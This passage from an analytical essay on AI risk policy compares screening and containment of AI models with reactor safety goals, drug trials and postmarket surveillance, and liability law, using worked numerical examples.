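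Copies of an AI model have no such survival threshold, because a single copy works just as well alone and can produce any number of others. Cooperating AI agents might have one, as in Crawley and Tanaka's model of agents that break into computers. An invasive species also runs out of habitat, whereas the number of running copies is limited mainly by the supply of chips.

The island model's conditions carry over better to AI. Nobody can eradicate open weights, which favours spending on screening. For a hosted model whose misuse grows gradually, a developer may do better spending on monitoring, since closing accounts early prevents most of the harm. But if the first successful attack would do nearly all the damage, as with foot-and-mouth disease, finding it early prevents little of the harm even when the model is hosted.

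## Evidence from reactors, medicines and liability law

Reactors and medicines resemble AI models more closely than pests do, because companies make them on purpose and regulators can demand proof of safety before anyone uses them. Regulators in both fields have long had to split their attention between preventing harm and limiting it. Liability law, which makes people pay for the harm they cause, adds the question of what gives a company reason to do either.

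### Two goals for one reactor

If a reactor loses its cooling, the fuel can overheat and melt, which engineers call core damage. People outside are largely safe as long as the radioactive material stays inside the containment building. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore looks separately at the frequency of core damage and of a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can shelter or leave.

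*Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2000) says that core damage should happen no more than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and a large early release no more than once in 100,000. A hundred reactors exactly at both limits would average one core damage accident per century and one large early release per millennium. These limits support a broader goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1 percent to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident or from cancer.

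Travers, then the NRC's senior manager, acknowledged that a separate goal for releases might be unnecessary, since the goal for accidental deaths already limits them. The argument for a separate goal was that it would clarify the need to balance prevention and mitigation. Without a goal for core damage, a reactor whose fuel melted once in 1,000 years could pass if its containment held 99 times out of 100.

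The two numbers still don't require a plant to have both kinds of protection. A reactor expected to suffer core damage once in 100,000 years would meet both numbers even without working containment. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) closes this gap by listing four layers of protection that a plant must not significantly weaken when it changes its design or operation: a design that avoids trouble, systems that prevent core damage, containment of radioactive material, and protection of the public through remote sites and evacuation. A calculation showing that the overall risk stays low is not enough to justify significantly weakening a layer, because the calculation leaves out failures nobody has foreseen.

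The layers don't have to be equally strong, but the NRC prefers equipment to procedures. A plant that replaces a safety system with extra inspections or training has to show that it isn't relying too heavily on those measures.

### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

According to NEI's *Safety*, a page by the US nuclear industry's association, mechanical failure and human error damaged the fuel at Three Mile Island in 1979, but the containment building worked. The third layer therefore held even though the second had failed.

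At Fukushima in 2011, one event damaged every layer of protection. An earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the tsunami then flooded most of its emergency generators and much of the electrical equipment. Without cooling, the fuel in three reactors melted. The loss of power also left operators without working instruments and made it hard to relieve pressure in the containments, which leaked. Hydrogen explosions wrecked reactor buildings. The earthquake and tsunami also damaged the roads and communications needed for evacuation. Multiplying the layers' separate failure rates would have badly understated the risk, as it does for any common-cause failure.

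Afterwards, an NRC task force recommended a regulatory framework that balances layered protection with risk calculations and includes requirements for events that plants were not originally designed to survive.

Fukushima also exposed a weakness in the release goal. More than 100,000 people left their homes, many for years, but a release that comes after an evacuation doesn't count as early, however much land it contaminates. Travers had considered but advised against a separate goal for contaminated land, partly because the tools for predicting contamination far from a plant were weak. A limit on AI risk that counts only deaths could similarly miss a long failure of banks or power grids.

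For AI, the reactor rules suggest setting separate minimum standards for screening and containment, so that a developer can't make up for neglecting one by doing well on the other. Under the earlier formula for residual risk, a developer can meet a 0.1 percent limit with a very sensitive screen and no containment. A reactor-style rule would forbid that, so a developer could publish the weights of a possibly dangerous model only if defences elsewhere in society were good enough to count as containment.

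The comparison is weaker when it comes to numbers, because engineers have records of how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has similar records for dangerous models. Attackers also search for the weakest layer of protection, unlike natural hazards such as tsunamis. A reactor's containment building is in place before anything goes wrong, but there is no equivalent for a model that has been downloaded.

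### What a drug trial cannot see

A company first tests a new medicine on a limited number of people. After approval, doctors and regulators watch for harm in the much larger number of people who take it. ICH's international guideline *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995) says about 1,500 people should have taken a drug for a long-term, non-life-threatening condition before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. It says trials aren't expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

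If a drug harms a share $p$ of patients, the chance of seeing at least one case among $n$ patients is $1-(1-p)^n$. For that chance to reach 95 percent,

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

This is the "rule of three". As Onakpoya (2017), in *Rare adverse events in clinical trials*, points out, a trial needs 3,000 patients to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case of a harm that affects 1 in 1,000. (The same rule explains why testers would need about 300 dangerous models to verify a screen with 99 percent sensitivity.)

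In practice many trials are smaller. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, counted how many people had taken each of 498 medicines before the European Union approved it between 2011 and 2023. The median was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for "orphan" medicines, which treat rare diseases. The table shows the chance of seeing at least one case among these and larger numbers of people.

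| People who took the drug | Harm to 1 in 100 | Harm to 1 in 1,000 | Harm to 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 333 | 96% | 28% | 3% |
| 1,787 | Nearly 100% | 83% | 16% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 95% |

If a million people then take the drug, a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 will strike about 100 of them.

Researchers may also see a case of harm without recognising that the drug caused it. The rule of three assumes that the harm never happens without the drug. Suppose that 1 percent of patients would have a heart attack anyway and the drug raises this to 1.1 percent. Among 3,000 patients, researchers would expect 33 heart attacks instead of 30, a difference that could easily be chance. Trials miss other harms because they are short and include few children or elderly people, two limitations listed in the US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical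 Therapeutics and the Recognition of Drug-Induced Disease*.

### What turned up after approval

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. According to the abstract, which katheride reproduces in *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, new safety problems emerged with 71 of them (32 percent) over a median of 11.7 years. The FDA issued 61 prominent "boxed" warnings and 59 safety communications, and three drugs left the market. The first problem typically emerged 4.2 years after approval. Problems were about twice as frequent among drugs approved close to the FDA's deadline. Time pressure may have weakened the screening, but the study could not show that the deadline was the cause.

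In a newer count covering more drugs, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues reported in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (February 2026) that the FDA had taken safety actions on 130 of the 560 new drugs it approved from 2001 to 2019, or 23 percent. After a 2007 law strengthened monitoring, the share of drugs with an action in their first five years fell from 21 to 14 percent, but this could be chance. Among drugs that did have an early action, the median wait for it fell from 3.1 years to 1.8.

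Counts like these depend on how hard people look for safety problems as well as on how dangerous the drugs are. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, examined 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early on limited evidence. They found later safety actions for 36 of them, using a broader definition that included routine label warnings. These actions affected 12 of the 13 drugs whose FDA-required follow-up studies included a safety analysis, and 24 of the 39 whose studies didn't.

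Some regulators openly accept testing on fewer people before approval in return for better monitoring afterwards. According to the ICH guideline, Japan could approve drugs after testing on as few as 500 people because it required surveillance afterwards. Europe seems to be moving the same way. Bouwman and colleagues found that the median number of people tested, across all medicines, fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to mostly below 900 from 2017 onwards. They also found that 82 percent of the medicines came with plans for extra monitoring.

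### Why recall matters so much

This trade is reasonable for drugs because regulators can still act on what they learn. According to *US postmarketed drug removals*, a boxed warning alerts doctors to a danger while the drug stays on sale, and withdrawal is for risks that can't be managed well enough. KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals* reports that the three drugs withdrawn in Downing's study were Bextra and Zelnorm, because of heart risks, and Raptiva, because of a rare and fatal brain infection. A withdrawn drug soon becomes scarce because its maker stops producing it and patients use up what is left.

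A developer can also withdraw an AI model that it hosts, but once it has released the weights openly, it can only issue the equivalent of a warning label. More monitoring can therefore make up for less testing only while the developer hosts the model.

Even for hosted models, the comparison with drug surveillance overstates how well post-release containment would work. Side effects usually strike patients one at a time, so regulators can use the first few cases to protect other patients, but the first successful attack with an AI model might do most of the damage. A rare side effect also stays rare, whereas attackers search for the one prompt in 100,000 that gets past a safeguard and then share it. Drug surveillance is also slow. Problems typically took 4.2 years to emerge, several times as long as open models have recently taken to match closed ones at hacking.

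### When one kind of protection replaces another

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-protection, which lowers the chance of a loss, from self-insurance, which lowers its size. For fires, safer wiring is self-protection and sprinklers are self-insurance. Screening is mostly self-protection, and much of containment is self-insurance.

Their best-known result, as summarised by Courbage (2001) in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*, is that bought insurance is a substitute for self-insurance but, surprisingly, can be a complement to self-protection. Insurance narrows the gap between good and bad outcomes, which normally gives people less reason to avoid the bad one, as Healthcare Economist quotes from the original paper. But an insurer that checks its customers' precautions and charges careful ones less gives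 them a new reason to take care. Ehrlich and Yin (2012), quoted in The Incidental Economist's *How many self insure?*, consider such checks unlikely in ordinary health insurance.

The result doesn't directly compare self-protection with self-insurance, but the same reasoning applies. Someone who spends $x$ on lowering the chance $p$ of a loss and $y$ on lowering its size $L$ faces an average cost of

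$$p(x)\,L(y) + x + y$$

Making a loss less likely is worth less when the loss is smaller. Suppose a test costs 7 and cuts the chance of a loss of 1,000 from 2 percent to 1 percent. It saves 10 on average, so it is worth buying. If containment has already halved the loss, the test saves only 5, and a developer who wants the lowest average cost will drop it. Testing and containment are therefore substitutes whenever they act on the same loss and the decision-maker cares only about the average, so even a careful developer may neglect one because of the other.

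A regulator could reverse this incentive, as an insurer does by monitoring its customers. For instance, the regulator could allow wider hosted access only to developers with good screening.

### Rules before and lawsuits after

Dropping the test is sensible only if the developer bears the whole loss. When the harm falls on strangers, the law can require precautions in advance or make the developer pay afterwards. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, argued that safety rules and liability can be complements under negligence law, where someone who causes harm pays only if a court decides that they took too little care. Economists had generally treated the two as substitutes.

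Nobody knows in advance how much care a court will demand. In the hypothetical example below, a lenient court would blame the developer for 30 percent of accidents after light testing, 25 percent after moderate testing and 20 percent after heavy testing. A demanding court would blame the developer for 100, 60 and 5 percent, respectively.

| Testing | Cost of testing | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's cost, lenient court | Developer's cost, demanding court |
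|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0 | 100 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Moderate | 20 | 50 | 70 | 32.5 | 50 |
| Heavy | 35 | 40 | 75 | 43 | 37 |

Moderate testing is best for society, but the developer would test too little if it expected the lenient court and too much if it expected the demanding one. A legal minimum of moderate testing would prevent too little testing but not too much. Kolstad and colleagues concluded that when rules and liability work together, regulators should set the standard below the level that would be best if regulation were used alone. Intuitively, the threat of a lawsuit still gives people some reason to do more than the standard requires.

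The original proof had a gap. It wrote the total cost of taking care $x$ as

$$TC(x) = C(x) + A(x)\,R(x)$$

where $C$ is the cost of care, $A$ is the average damages over all cases and $R$ is the chance that a court finds fault. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment under the same title, pointed out that $A$ should be the average only over cases in which the court does find fault, and those may differ from the rest. They showed that the proof works under two further assumptions: courts award the harm that people could have expected beforehand, not the harm that occurred, and the chance of an accident doesn't depend on the court's view.

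### Rich and poor defendants

Schmitz (2000) objected more fundamentally, in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, that regulation alone could always produce the best level of care in the 1990 model, so the model gave no reason to have liability as well. An earlier model by Steven Shavell did give a reason, but only by assuming that courts repeatedly make the same errors, such as failing to raise damages to make up for culprits who escape liability.

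Schmitz offered a simpler reason, that some defendants can pay and others can't. In Schmitz's model, each company knows how much harm it might cause, but the regulator knows only the average and has to set one standard for all. Liability makes rich companies match their care to the danger, but poor companies take too little care because they can lose only what they own.

Suppose care $x$ runs from 0 to 1, costs $50x^2$ and leaves a $1-x$ chance of an accident. An accident would cause a harm of 20 at half the companies and 80 at the other half, so the best levels of care are 0.2 and 0.8. In each group, half the companies have assets of 10 and half have assets of 100. The table gives the average cost of care and harm per company.

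| Policy | Poor companies | Rich companies | All companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Standard of 0.5 alone | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Liability alone | 45.5 | 33 | 39.3 |
| Liability and a standard of 0.5 | 37.5 | 35.3 | 36.4 |
| Liability and a standard of 0.4 | 38 | 34 | 36 |

The best standard for regulation alone is 0.5. With liability added, 0.4 is better, because a lower standard makes rich companies with fairly safe activities waste less effort. So Schmitz confirms the advice to relax the standard, but for a different reason. The combination is the best policy here, saving 14 compared with 12.5 for regulation alone and 10.7 for liability alone. It isn't superadditive, because it saves less than the sum of the two separate savings.

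If the regulator could set a different standard for each level of wealth, differences in wealth would no longer be a reason to use both safety standards and liability on the same company. Poor companies would face a standard and rich ones only lawsuits, which Schmitz notes might violate the principle of equal treatment. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* (2019) also supports combining the two, because money can't fully compensate people for death or serious injury.

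### Losses that nobody can pay

No company could pay for all the harm from a large enough catastrophe. A developer worth $1 trillion that causes $20 trillion of harm can lose at most a twentieth of that amount, and a start-up worth $1 billion can lose one part in 20,000. Raising damages to make up for culprits who escape doesn't help, since companies that can't pay the original sum can't pay a larger one. If no company in the example owned more than 10, liability would add nothing to the standard of 0.5. Schmitz proves more generally that regulation alone is best when everyone's wealth is equally low.

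For AI, this favours using lawsuits to check moderate harms, such as a badly supervised agent breaking into a few companies, and mandatory screening for catastrophic harms. It also depends on a regulator being able to tell good screening from bad, which is doubtful because the sensitivity of screening is hard to measure.

Liability is a looser parallel to containment than drug surveillance is, because a lawsuit does not stop a dangerous capability from spreading. Liability works mainly by encouraging developers to act early to avoid being sued. A model's host can keep responding to the threat of a lawsuit for as long as the model runs, but a developer that has published the weights has already made its most important decision. A later lawsuit may still compensate some victims and make other developers more cautious.
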